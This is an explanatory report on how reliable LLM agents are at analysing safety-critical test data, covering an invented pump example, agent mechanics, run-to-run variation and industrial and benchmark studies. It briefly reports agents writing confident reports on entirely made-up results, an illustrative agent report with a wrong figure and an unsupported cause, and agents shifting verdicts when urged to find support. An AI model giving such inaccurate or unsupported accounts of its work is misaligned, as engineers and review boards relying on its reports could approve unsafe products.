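# LLM agents in the analysis of safety-critical engineering test data: how reliable they are and what oversight they need

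## What test data analysis involves and where an LLM agent enters it

Test data analysis turns the results of a test into a decision about a product. Test data means all the records from a test: measured signals, logs, pass or fail verdicts, configuration records and technicians' notes. The decision matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. These include train controls, aircraft parts and spacecraft.

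Engineers do most of this work with plots, scripts and a lot of reading. Since about 2025, some have tried giving part of it to large language model (LLM) agents. An LLM is a program that generates text piece by piece, and an agent is an LLM set up to call tools (searches, database queries, other programs) in a loop until it produces a final answer. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in Train Control Software* (Hermawan, Bucaioni and colleagues) reports a trial of LLMs without tools on failed tests at the train maker Alstom. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for the nightly test failures at Westermo, a Swedish network equipment company. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes an agent that prepared load data for a strength analysis at GKN Aerospace,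 which makes jet engine components.

### From requirement to sign-off

An invented example is a pump that feeds a water-mist fire-suppression system. The pump must keep up enough pressure, through long use, for the nozzles to make a fine mist. Engineers turn this requirement into an acceptance criterion, the limit that decides whether an article passes. Here, outlet pressure must be at least 50.0 bar throughout every endurance run. They fix the limit before the test so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result. In its Systems Engineering Handbook, NASA likewise expects each requirement to have an acceptance criterion before verification begins.

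Under the testing standard of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2022), European space projects hold three formal reviews around each block of tests. Before the run, participants in the test readiness review go through the procedures, the instrument calibration and the completeness of the pass/fail criteria. After the run, a post-test review confirms that the team has recorded and archived all the data. The team releases the test facility and dismantles the set-up only after this review. A test review board later examines all the results and decides whether the test met its objectives.

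Engineers may reach the verdict by comparing the lowest reading with the limit, but ECSS also requires them to allow for measurement uncertainty. A reading of 50.1 bar from a gauge that may be off by 0.2 bar does not show that the pump delivered at least 50.0 bar. Engineers must also record any anomaly during the test, whatever the verdict, and look for trends across sequences of tests. NASA gives similar advice in the introduction to its chapter on building and verifying products, which says to analyse all the test data for trends as well as anomalies.

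When a result departs from what the engineers expected, NASA tells them to stop and write a discrepancy report. They then have to find out whether the fault is in the product or the test, if possible while the set-up is still intact. Finding out why a test failed is called root cause analysis, and it is slow. At Alstom, according to Hermawan and colleagues, an engineer first reads the log of the failed test. If the log does not show the cause, the engineer inspects the signal values with a diagnostic tool, looks for errors in the test script, and then checks the configuration. If these checks find no fault in the test, the engineer reports to the developers. Jansson and colleagues found practitioners at Westermo doing comparable work by hand across several sources of data.

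If the product itself does not conform, it needs a repair, a redesign or a formal waiver, and often a retest. Under the European rules, a nonconformance review board decides how much to retest. According to NASA, verification ends when there is documented evidence of compliance or a waiver and the team has closed every discrepancy report. The engineers put the data, the product version, the verdicts and the discrepancies into a verification report. In certification, the responsible authority audits this evidence, so the report's numbers reach people who were not at the test.

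### Three jobs for an agent

An LLM agent that summarises a failed test drafts the account an engineer would otherwise assemble from logs, signals and notes. A correct summary identifies the run and the configuration of the test article, states which criterion the article missed and by how much, and includes every recorded event that could bear on the failure. It gives a cause only where the record supports one. "Unknown" can be the right answer, and Hermawan and colleagues included it among the five causes their models had to choose from.

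Comparing performance between runs or campaigns is closer to calculation. Suppose the pump goes through two campaigns of 12 endurance runs each, the first with its original shaft seal and the second with a seal from a new supplier. The lowest outlet pressure in each run, in bar, is as follows.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
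| Campaign 1 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| Campaign 2 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 51.5 | 51.4 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 51.0 | 50.9 | 50.7 | 50.6 | 50.5 |

All 24 runs pass. A correct comparison covers all of them, uses the same quantity and unit for both campaigns, and gives enough detail for another engineer to recompute it. The average of the run minimums fell from 52.0 bar in the first campaign to 51.2 bar in the second, where the lowest reading was 50.5 bar. The comparison should also include the fact that the pressure fell with every run of the second campaign, which matters more than the change in the average or the lowest reading.

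The quantity an agent chooses to measure can determine its answer. In the finance study *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents independently analysed the same New York Stock Exchange trading data. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found it rising by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found it falling by 4.6%. Both measures are established in the field. An engineer who asks whether "the pressure" has changed leaves the agent a similar choice, because it can use the average, minimum or final pressure in each run.

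Agents also use test records to answer engineers' questions, such as whether a pump has ever set off a vibration alarm. An agent can support a yes by citing the record of an alarm, but a no is harder to support because the search must have covered every place where someone might have noted one, including free-text notes. If the records cannot settle the question, the agent should say so.

### How the agent produces its report

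The model itself only takes in text and puts out text. Ordinary software around it runs the tools. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the arrangement in OpenAI's coding agent, and the GKN agent works on the same principle. If an engineer asks for a comparison of the two pump campaigns, the steps are these:

1. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the engineer's request. The prompt goes into the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can process at one time. The window's size is counted in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short groups of digits.
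2. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and appends it to the text. The computation then repeats for the token after that.
3. The finished text is either a message to the engineer or a tool call. A tool call consists of the name of a tool and its arguments, for instance a database query for the lowest outlet pressure in each run of campaign 2.
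4. The software runs the query. The query is a deterministic tool, meaning a program that gives the same output for the same input.
5. The software appends the returned rows to the context window and runs the model again, which may lead to further calls.
6. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool call. That message is the final report.

Tools help because the model otherwise has only its training to draw on. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues give the example of asking for the yield strength of a titanium alloy, Ti-6Al-4V, at 400 °C. In their illustration, the model answers 880 megapascals without tools, which is a value for room temperature, and 620 after querying a materials database.

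A tool can return only what the agent requests, and a fact that never enters the context window cannot inform the report. Facts can also be lost after they enter it. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and when the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. According to Bolin, one of these items is encrypted, so an engineer cannot read it to check whether a particular alarm was kept. The decision to stop is sampled like the rest of the model's output. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues list typical reasons for stopping, including that the tool results seem sufficient, that information is missing, or that the agent has met an obstacle it cannot get round. No separate program checks that the agent has looked at all the records unless engineers build one.

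Suppose, then, that the agent returns this report on the pump:

> All 24 runs met the acceptance criterion. The lowest outlet pressure in the second campaign was 50.7 bar, compared with 51.9 bar in the first. The difference is due to warmer inlet water during the second campaign.

The report's opening sentence is correct because the agent took it from a table of verdicts, but the figure of 50.7 bar is wrong. The database returns ten rows at a time, and the agent never requested the remaining two, so it reported the lowest value from the first ten runs. The lowest value across all twelve runs is 50.5 bar, which puts the margin above the limit at 0.5 bar instead of the reported 0.7.

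The report also omits a relevant fact. During run 7 of the second campaign, a vibration alarm sounded for four minutes and then cleared. A technician wrote this down, but the agent did not open the notes. Warmer water is a plausible cause, but nobody measured the inlet temperature in either campaign, and nothing else in the record supports it. The new seal is another possible cause, but the pressures alone do not prove that either.

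### Why the same question gets different answers

If the engineer repeats the request, the next report may differ. The simplest reason is sampling. Suppose that when the model reaches the cause in its report, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to a continuation about the seal, 0.3 to one about the water and 0.1 to everything else. Over many repetitions with the same data in the context window, the cause given will be the seal in about six reports out of ten and the water in about three.

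Many models have a setting called temperature that controls this. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable. In practice the output often still varies, which Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces to computer arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is and changes the order of additions, so the probabilities shift slightly with other people's traffic. Thinking Machines' remedy is to keep the order of additions the same for every batch size, but a company that rents a model over the internet can seldom apply it.

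A tiny shift can have large effects, because one changed token early in a long output alters everything after it. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing patient details from medical notes, lists this effect among the sources of variation between runs. The researchers also met a newer obstacle when Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, did not accept the temperature setting, so they could not make it choose the most probable token at each step.

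*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents vary between runs. It ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as searching email and scheduling meetings, for a total of 1,140 runs at temperature 1.0. For every pair of runs on the same task, it counted the edits needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from one. The average similarity was 0.87. The arguments passed to the tools agreed less, at 0.69 on a scale where 1 means identical, and fewer than 5% of the final texts matched exactly. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

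The half of the conditions with more consistent tool choice reached 90.2% correct, compared with 61.2% for the other half. Variation in the arguments showed no such relation to failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign. It may not be benign in test data analysis. Searching an address book for "Alice" or "alice" gives the same result, but in a test database the arguments are the signal name, the time window and the range of runs, and a small change in them produced the 50.7 in the pump report. The models tested, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind those now on sale.

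Agents can differ, too, because they analyse the data in different but defensible ways. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate, and collected 4,946 runs across three datasets and four models. The datasets came from social science and a trial of programming tools, not from engineering tests. Agents working on the same data reached opposite conclusions about the hypothesis, even after a second AI had screened out the third of the runs with clear faults. The share of "supported" verdicts was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among agents strongly urged to find support for the hypothesis than among agents told it was implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible, without such urging, had a modest effect. Asking an agent to show that the new seal performs as well as the old one is closer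 to urging it to find support.

The choice of model can change the analysis even when the instructions stay the same. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet chose one family of measures for market efficiency, while every agent running on Claude Opus chose another. A team that switches models may therefore get a different answer to the same question.

Some of this variation is harmless. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) sensibly proposes checking whether runs differ in properties that the surrounding process depends on. A review board can treat two pump reports as equivalent if they differ in wording but both give 50.5 bar, but not if one of them gives 50.7. Agreement between runs proves little by itself, because an agent that reads only the first ten rows every time will report 50.7 every time.

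### From a wrong answer to harm

The most dangerous mistakes are silent errors, wrong values or statements that trigger no warning and are then used in a decision. In the GKN case, the engine manufacturer delivered its load data with four changes from the previous analysis, and Pradas-Gómez and colleagues describe how each would affect a conventional script. New names for points on the structure would make the calculation fail, so someone would notice. After a switch from metric to imperial units, the script would still run, but it would read pounds-force as newtons and make the forces too small by a factor of about 4.4. The manufacturer had also asked for a correction factor of 1.04 on forces in one direction, and a script without it would run without an error but use loads that are too low.

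A wrong number like this does the most damage once somebody copies it into certification evidence, because later readers have little reason to recompute a figure in a verification report. A reader who relied on the 50.7 bar figure would think the pump had 40% more margin than the measurements show.

Shrinking margins are easy to miss because each run passes. The pump's verdicts are the same for the first campaign, where the pressure held steady, and the second, where it fell in every run. If the report gives only verdicts and a lowest value, the review board may approve a pump that drops below 50.0 bar after a few more runs, possibly during a fire when people are relying on the mist.

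A defect can also be explained away, and this happened without any AI in NASA's work with Starliner, Boeing's crew capsule. On its second uncrewed test flight, in May 2022, three thrusters at the rear of the capsule were declared failed. NASASpaceflight (2026), a news outlet, quotes NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, on the investigations of the two uncrewed flights. He said they often stopped at the direct cause or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly", and some of the diagnoses were wrong because investigators had not followed the data rigorously enough. In June 2024 Starliner flew with two astronauts and lost its ability to manoeuvre as it approached the space station. The mission regained control before docking and nobody was hurt, but NASA brought the capsule home without its crew and later classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its highest category. The investigators blamed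 a combination of hardware failures, gaps in qualification, leadership and culture, so the earlier diagnoses are only part of the explanation. They do show that investigators can accept an explanation before the data have settled the question. An agent can supply such explanations in seconds, and in pilot runs Bertran and colleagues saw some agents write confident reports on results that were entirely made up.

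The warm-water theory could also misdirect an investigation. Engineers might spend weeks cooling the inlet water while the actual fault, in the seal or elsewhere, remains. Evidence that an inspection could have found on the first day may also be lost, because the team takes the set-up apart once the post-test review has released the pump and the test stand.

### Advice, or a replacement for a check

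Whether an error gets that far depends on who else looks at the data. In advisory use, an engineer still examines the data and reaches a verdict, using the agent's report as an additional source. In the other kind of use, the report replaces a check that a person would otherwise make. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether anyone would still have done the check if the agent's report were deleted.

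An engineer who uses the pump report as advice plots the 24 values, sees the slope, and finds 50.5 where the report has 50.7. These findings also give the engineer reason to doubt the sentence about the water. If the report instead goes straight into the review board's file, all three errors go with it. Safety standards are stricter about this second use and may require evidence about the tool itself, a process known as tool qualification.

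An agent's role can easily shift from advising engineers to replacing their checks without anyone deciding that it should. Hermawan and colleagues describe supporting test engineers with log analysis, but in the same sentence they expect this to "eliminate the need for them to manually inspect the logs in depth", which means the agent would replace that inspection. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues take a firmer position, in which the engineer "delegates execution but not responsibility", reviews the agent's plan and signs off the outputs. But a signature alone does not keep the use advisory, because an engineer who signs the pump report without opening the data is responsible for a result that nobody has checked.

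An agent that sorts failed tests can be advisory for the failures engineers go on to investigate and replace the investigation of the rest. Suppose it marks some of each night's failures as known faults, so that engineers can spend the morning on the others. If one of the marked tests failed because of a new defect, no engineer will look at it that morning.

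## Industrial case studies of failed-test analysis

Few companies have published results from using an LLM to analyse real failed tests. Of the published trials, Alstom's is the most useful for safety-critical work because its experts established why each test had failed, which let the researchers mark every answer right or wrong.

### Fifteen failed tests at Alstom

The software under test was a train control and management system, which coordinates a train's propulsion, brakes, doors and passenger information. Alstom runs these tests on a digital twin, a simulation of the train's onboard software. Hermawan and colleagues took 15 logs of failed tests, and the experts matched each one by hand to one of five causes:

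- misconfiguration: someone set the test up incorrectly
- signal timeout: a signal did not reach the expected condition in time
- expired bugfix: the test relied on an outdated or irrelevant fix
- aborted test: the run ended prematurely
- unknown: the log alone does not reveal the cause

The researchers pasted each log into a web chat with seven models. The prompt listed the five causes and told the model to reason step by step, choose one cause and suggest what to do next. A model scored a point only if its label matched the experts' exactly. The researchers also rated its reasoning from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant it was in line with the experts' thinking.

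| Model | Correct causes out of 15 | Average reasoning score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 10 | 4.21 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 3.80 |
| DeepSeek V3 0324 | 5 | 3.73 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 5 | 3.13 |
| QwB 32B | 4 | 3.67 |
| Aion-1.0 | 4 | 3.27 |
| GPT o3-mini | 1 | 3.93 |

Random guessing among five labels would get three of the 15 logs right on average, so most of these models did little better than chance and o3-mini did worse. Gemini did clearly better, with 10 correct (66.7%), but with so few logs its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. All the models date from around spring 2025 or earlier, and a current model might do much better on the same logs.

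The reasoning scores are more worrying than the accuracy. GPT o3-mini gave the wrong cause for 14 of the 15 logs, yet its reasoning received the second-highest score. The scores reflect the researchers' own judgement, but the scores suggest that an engineer cannot tell whether a diagnosis is correct by how sensible the explanation sounds.

In one of the errors, the test had been aborted, but the model answered "signal timeout". The last log entry recorded that the test was waiting up to ten seconds for a signal, and the step was still marked as in progress. The header gave the duration of the whole test as zero, a clue that the run had not finished. The model detected that the log ended abruptly and inferred that the ten seconds had run out, although the log did not record this. In the log of a genuine timeout, the step was marked as failed, with the message "Returned after 10050 ms". The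 aborted test's log had no such message.

Labelling an aborted test as a timeout leads engineers to look for a fault in the signal instead of whatever stopped the run. For another log, a model did notice the zero duration, compared it with timestamps covering seven minutes, and answered "test aborted". A short script could flag every log with a duration of zero.

The models also had less information than an engineer would, because they could not look up signal values, the test script or the configuration. The researchers had reduced each log to its test steps, results, timestamps and messages, and had masked project and signal names. A wrong setting may leave little trace in these reduced logs, so some of the low scores may reflect missing evidence rather than poor reasoning. Hermawan and colleagues still conclude that LLMs are not yet reliable enough to replace manual analysis in safety-critical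 work.

A follow-up, *Let's Read the Log*, added Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental and Amazon Nova 2 Lite to the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental still had the best result, 66.7%. When a log was longer than a model's context window, the model could not reliably identify the cause. Models with long context windows tended to be more accurate than smaller models, but they may also be better in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the window. Software that feeds whole logs to a model should check their length first and refuse, or at least warn, when one does not fit. Silently cutting off the end could remove the lines that record the failure.

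### Abnormal entries that the models missed

Alstom staff have tried LLMs on a related task, finding abnormal entries in the logs of railway signalling systems. These logs come from systems in service, not from tests, so they provide only indirect evidence about failed-test analysis. In *Leveraging Few-Shot In-Context Learning for Scaling Railway Log Anomaly Detection*, Possamaï, Bonangi and colleagues (2026) first used a conventional program to group about five million messages into 468 templates. Troubleshooters labelled 212 of these, only 8% of them as abnormal. The models received some of the labelled templates as examples and had to classify others.

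When given the most examples, GPT-4.1 found 65% of the abnormal templates, and 65% of the templates it flagged were abnormal. GPT-o1-mini found 83%, but more than two thirds of its flags were false alarms. Possamaï and colleagues consider a missed anomaly much worse than a false alarm, because troubleshooters can discard an irrelevant entry but may never see a critical one that the model left out. By that standard even 83% is poor, and the figure is imprecise because only about 17 of the 212 templates (8%) were abnormal.

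Another limitation is that, to save money, the method removes the variable values from each message before passing it to the model. If a message reports a brake pressure, the model gets the same text whether the pressure is normal or dangerously low. Engineers who copy this approach need a separate check on the numbers.

### An agent for Westermo's nightly failures

Jansson and colleagues built an LLM agent that investigates failed tests at Westermo. For each failed test, the agent looks up which network devices took part and collects logs from them and from the controller that ran the test. Its report gives the most likely cause, a confidence level, the supporting log entries, its reasoning, suggested next steps, and any assumptions and limitations.

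The researchers built two versions, both on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In one, a single agent did everything. In the other, a coordinating agent divided the work among four specialised agents, which looked up the test information, identified the devices, analysed the logs and wrote the report. Westermo's experts helped choose four real failures. The researchers used two to refine the prompts and tools, then evaluated each version 30 times on each of the other two, for a total of 120 runs.

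The single agent took about 40 seconds per report and cost about 0.75 Swedish kronor, or 7 cents. The group of agents took about 130 seconds and cost 1.5 to 1.75 kronor. Six practitioners rated one report from each version for each of the two failures. They preferred the single agent's report on the first failure and the group's report on the second, and in the discussion afterwards most saw no systematic difference. So for a task of this size, the extra agents added time and cost without clearly improving quality.

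The researchers also measured consistency. Another LLM compared the causes and evidence in the 30 reports for each combination and grouped those with similar conclusions. Consistency was the size of the largest group divided by 30. If 24 of the 30 reports give a faulty cable as the cause, consistency is 0.8, whether or not the cable was faulty.

The single agent was more consistent on both failures, and most consistent on the second, but its report on the second failure received the worst ratings of the four. This evidence is weak because each practitioner saw only one fixed report out of the 30 and nobody checked the LLM's grouping by hand. To reduce cost, the researchers stripped each log entry down to its timestamp and message. This removed about 80% of the text in every run and could have caused the same error to recur across runs.

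Nobody had independently established the true causes of the two failures, so the correctness ratings are opinions and do not show how often the agent was right. The researchers also did not time engineers doing the same analysis by hand. The 40 seconds covers only generating a report. An engineer still has to read it, open the logs and perhaps follow a false lead, so the study does not show that the agent saves time.

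Engineers repeatedly said the log entries cited as evidence were among the most valuable parts of the agent's reports. The entries gave them a place to start even when they rejected the agent's diagnosis. However, some reports cited wrong timestamps, which made the entries difficult to find. Engineers also found the confidence level hard to interpret. Several of their requests were modest, such as direct links to the logs and shorter explanations.

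Practitioners also worried that the agent could mislead them. If it describes part of a log as normal, one participant said, "then you might not even think about looking there". This effect can last after the engineer has put the report aside. Practitioners thought the agent would add little for familiar failures and more for unfamiliar ones, or for less experienced colleagues. But someone who does not know the system is also less likely to recognise a wrong cause. A cautious design could show the log entries first and hide the proposed cause until the engineer has looked at them.

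### Why Google's success rate is higher

Google has by far the largest published deployment of this kind, although it covers ordinary software and not safety-critical products. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Diagnose, a tool that diagnoses failures in integration tests, which check whether separate pieces of software work together. When a test fails, the tool merges all the relevant logs in chronological order and sends them to Gemini 2.5 Flash with a long list of instructions. The model makes no tool calls, so Auto-Diagnose is a fixed procedure and not an agent.

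Three experienced developers reviewed output from Google's tool for 71 randomly selected failures from 39 teams and judged 64 diagnoses (90%) successful. The Google and Alstom studies counted success differently, so this rate is not directly comparable with Alstom's 66.7%. Google counted a diagnosis as successful if its conclusion or any log line it cited gave accurate context for the root cause, while Alstom required the exact label. The Alstom report that mislabelled an aborted test as a timeout pointed to the entry where the log broke off, so it might well have passed under Google's rule.

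Google's rule makes sense for saving a developer from searching a median of 2,801 log lines, but it is too generous if someone enters the stated cause in a discrepancy report without opening the logs. The reviewers also knew the testing infrastructure but did not own the code that had failed, so they may have accepted some wrong explanations.

In all seven unsuccessful cases, crashes had kept log files from being saved properly, so the evidence was incomplete. Under its prompt, the model must not draw a conclusion when it lacks logs from the component that failed, and must state which logs it needs. After launch, the tool requested more information in this way in about 20 diagnoses, which helped Google find faults in its own test infrastructure. This is one of the more encouraging results for safety-critical testing, because an agent that stops when evidence is missing can alert engineers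 to lost data they did not know about.

The developers were less pleased with requests for more information. One asked, "Doesn't it have all the logs?" Google generally requires tools that post comments during code review to keep their share of "not helpful" responses below 10%. If users mark down every report that asks for more information, such a rule rewards guessing. A company that tests brakes or pumps should count justified requests for missing evidence as correct answers.

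Google's usage figures measure the tool's popularity but are weak evidence of its accuracy. From May 2025 it ran 224,782 times on 52,635 different tests and received 517 responses, or about one for every 435 runs. Only 5.8% of the responses were "not helpful", but 84% came from reviewers clicking "Please fix", which asks the code's author to act on the diagnosis. Among the code authors who rated the diagnosis itself, 51 (63%) found it helpful and 30 did not. Ziftci and colleagues suggest that people are more inclined to report bad experiences than good ones, but a developer who follows a plausible wrong diagnosis may not realise there is anything to report.

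### Trials on cars, spacecraft and reactors

The studies so far mostly concern text logs. Many safety-critical tests also produce long sensor recordings, and research on these is at an earlier stage.

Car makers test electronic control units on hardware-in-the-loop rigs, which connect the real unit to a simulated vehicle. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch, 2026) explains that a conventional tool can report that a signal has crossed a threshold but not the type or location of the fault that caused this. The paper's method gives open-source LLMs a written description of how the sensor behaved and asks for a diagnosis. The diagnosis therefore depends heavily on what the description includes. If it gives a signal's average and range but leaves out a short dropout, the model cannot diagnose the dropout.

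*LLM Ensemble Fault Classification for Automotive HiL Validation* (2026) combines several LLMs and evaluates them on data from simulated petrol and electric vehicles. Researchers can know the true fault in simulated data, which is a great advantage over the Westermo study, but the data contains only faults that somebody thought to simulate.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (2026) includes a case study of a real anomaly in orbit. It is also designed to test whether the alarms are early and accurate enough for operators to use. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on satellites that recover from faults automatically, summarises the results as good enough on single signals but poor on telemetry with many signals. Supplying the models with retrieved reference material did not help. This summary is not neutral, because *PHOENIX* uses the finding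 to argue for its own approach, which trains a model on spacecraft data. If the summary is right, the weakness is serious for engineering tests. A failing pump seal, for instance, might show up only as a small pressure drop together with a small rise in vibration, neither of which looks alarming alone.

The nuclear example is a monitoring system, not a tool for analysing failed tests. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a test rig whose operators can ask an LLM about live sensor data. Conventional code calculates quantities such as total power and average heater temperature and passes the results to the LLM, so the LLM does not have to do that arithmetic.

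### How far use has spread

Readers can easily overestimate how many organisations use LLMs on safety-critical test data, because announcements often describe an "AI" or data platform without making clear how the customer uses it.

Sift, a company founded by former SpaceX engineers, sells a platform for storing and analysing telemetry, the measurements that machines send back during tests and operation. Aviation Week's *Sift Brings SpaceX-Inspired Test Data Tools To Heart Aerospace* reports that the electric aircraft developer Heart uses the platform for ground and flight tests of its X1 demonstrator. Heart's engineers could use an LLM with the platform, but the article does not establish that they do. According to its release notes for *September 2026*, Sift introduced a connection for agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which it offers to every customer. Sift lists the launch company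 United Launch Alliance and the autonomous aviation company Reliable Robotics among its production customers, but this does not establish that either uses an LLM. Sift's overview says the platform saved 5,000 hours of engineering time at Astrolab, which is developing a lunar rover, but that claim is about the whole platform and not about an agent's accuracy.

Sift's announcement of its agent connection describes a user at Plantd, which makes building panels. In his first three weeks, the connection handled 256 tool calls over 18 sessions. He used to export the data from each test, paste it into Claude and write up the results, but now the agent does all of this from a single request. "I don't really do manual data analysis anymore," he says. That may be reasonable for panel production, but in a safety-critical test it would mean that the agent had replaced a human check.

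He also values being able to switch from the average to the median, discard the start-up period or add three more runs with a one-sentence request. This helps with exploring data, but it also makes it easy to keep changing the analysis until a comparison looks good. Engineers should therefore settle on the measure and the runs before they ask whether a criterion is met.

In Sift, tools that change or archive existing records are off by default, and the agent has only the permissions of the engineer using it. These safeguards are sensible ways to protect the data, but they don't prevent wrong answers about it. Sift's announcement gives no error rate.

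Siemens Industry Software has built an agent to diagnose failures in the company's own software tests. *WhoBrokeMyTest* (Gavrilă, Lăzărescu and Daicu, 2025) estimates that the agent could save each development team about 10 days per release cycle. This estimate does not show how many of the agent's diagnoses were correct.

In MIT's 2026 JARVIS challenge, 31 undergraduates in seven teams had four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine with AI as their main engineering partner. According to MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?*, they used AI, including LLMs, to summarise textbooks, learn design software, find suppliers, make spreadsheets and compare designs. One team made an agent its project manager. This account, by the organisers, does not mention any use of LLMs to analyse test data. Students complained of made-up information, excessive agreement with the user and a lack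 of physical understanding.

The winning team had been reluctant to use AI. Another finalist had relied on it heavily and was the only team whose small test combustor ignited at the first attempt, but its full engine test ended early when the rotor seized. Neither result is much evidence about AI, because the teams also differed in experience, and performance rose strongly with the students' year of study. MIT AeroAstro reports no error rates.

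### From case studies to an error rate

A single case is enough to prove that an error can occur. The Alstom study, for example, showed that an LLM can fail to distinguish a timeout from an aborted test. Case studies also uncover practical problems that are easy to overlook in a laboratory, such as logs lost in a crash or timestamps that lead an engineer to the wrong place. They are much worse at showing how often errors occur, because neither fifteen logs from one company nor two failures that experts helped to select can establish a reliable error rate.

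The studies of failed tests also do not examine whether an agent would notice a problem in a test that passed, such as the steady loss of pressure in the pump example. Every investigation begins after a test has failed, when an engineer already knows that something is wrong. Missing a problem is probably most dangerous in a test that passed, because no one already suspects that something is wrong.

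Companies could collect much better evidence during their normal work. For each failed test, they could leave the agent's report unopened while an engineer investigates. Once the engineer has fixed the fault and a repeat test has confirmed the cause, a colleague could compare the report with the engineer's findings. Recording how long the engineer took would supply the manual baseline that Westermo lacked. For passed tests, engineers could do the same with a random sample of records and count the anomalies that the agent missed. A site with failures every night would soon collect more cases than Alstom and Westermo have published between them.

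## Benchmarks on finding the cause of a failure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. In fault diagnosis, researchers usually know the answers because they caused the faults themselves. This avoids the main weakness of the case studies, in which experts had established the true cause of only a few failures. Researchers can also include hundreds of faults, add runs without faults, and change one condition at a time. But the faults are usually simpler than those on a real test bench.

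### Changed parameters in simulated machines

*TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) is the closest of these benchmarks to engineering test data. It uses simulated sensor recordings of three mechanical systems: a bouncing ball, a mass that bounces between two walls on a tilted rail, and a block that slides on a slope while a periodic force pushes it. In each recording, either one physical parameter changes abruptly at an unknown moment or nothing changes. For the ball, the parameter can be its mass, gravity, air drag or the coefficient of restitution, which sets how much speed the ball keeps after a bounce. The agent must pick the changed parameter from a list that also includes "no parameter change".

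The researchers set the parameters, so they know the right answer for every run, but the recording does not always show it. A change in restitution after the last bounce has no effect on the recording, and a change before the first bounce looks as if the new value had applied from the start. Once the ball lies still, the contact signal depends only on mass times gravity, so doubling either has the same effect.

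To filter out such cases, the researchers simulate two more runs for each changed run, one with the old value throughout and one with the new value throughout. They compare the changed run with each of these, signal by signal:

R = (root mean square difference between the two recordings) ÷ (expected noise in that signal)

The changed run is kept only if R is above 2 in at least one signal in both comparisons. For instance, if the velocities differ by 0.3 metres per second and the noise is 0.1, R is 3 and the run passes that comparison. Hand-written rules for each system also remove runs that a change in a different parameter would explain equally well.

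This makes the scoring fair, but it also removes the cases where the data are insufficient to answer the question, so TraceBench cannot test whether an agent would recognise such a case.

The researchers tested four agents, each with a different model. In the main experiment, every agent received a description of the system and three labelled examples of each possible answer. The last column of the table shows results from a further test in which the agents received no description and the signals and possible answers had no meaningful names.

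| Model | Correct, low noise | Correct, high noise | Correct, high noise, no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 83.3% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.3% | 59.3% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 56.0% | 31.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 29.3% | 30.0% | not tested |

Each percentage is based on 150 recordings, and random guessing would score 18.9%. At the high noise level, which is four times the low one, GPT-5.5 scored 10 percentage points lower and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26 points lower, so an agent that does well on clean recordings may do much worse on a noisy rig.

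Removing the description lowered GPT-5.5's score by 32 points (95% confidence interval 18 to 46). Removing the labelled examples did no measurable harm, and both models tested this way scored slightly higher without them. This suggests that a good description of the test article and its signals helps an agent more than a handful of examples of past failures.

The researchers also asked the agents to write a program that would diagnose each recording, instead of giving the answers directly. Engineers can inspect and reuse such a program. At low noise, GPT-5.5's programs correctly diagnosed 85.3% of the recordings the model could examine while writing the code, but only 67.1% of new recordings. A team that gets a diagnostic script from an agent should test it on data the agent could not access.

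Conventional classifiers did far worse than the best agents. Given the same three examples per answer, the best classifier reached 30.0% at low noise. This comparison favors the agents, because the classifiers had no description of the physics. A program that fits the known equations of motion to the data, or an engineer with a plotting tool, would be a stronger comparison, but the study includes neither. The agents rarely looked at plots and worked mostly from printed numbers. GPT-5.5 looked at the most plots, averaging fewer than one per batch of ten recordings.

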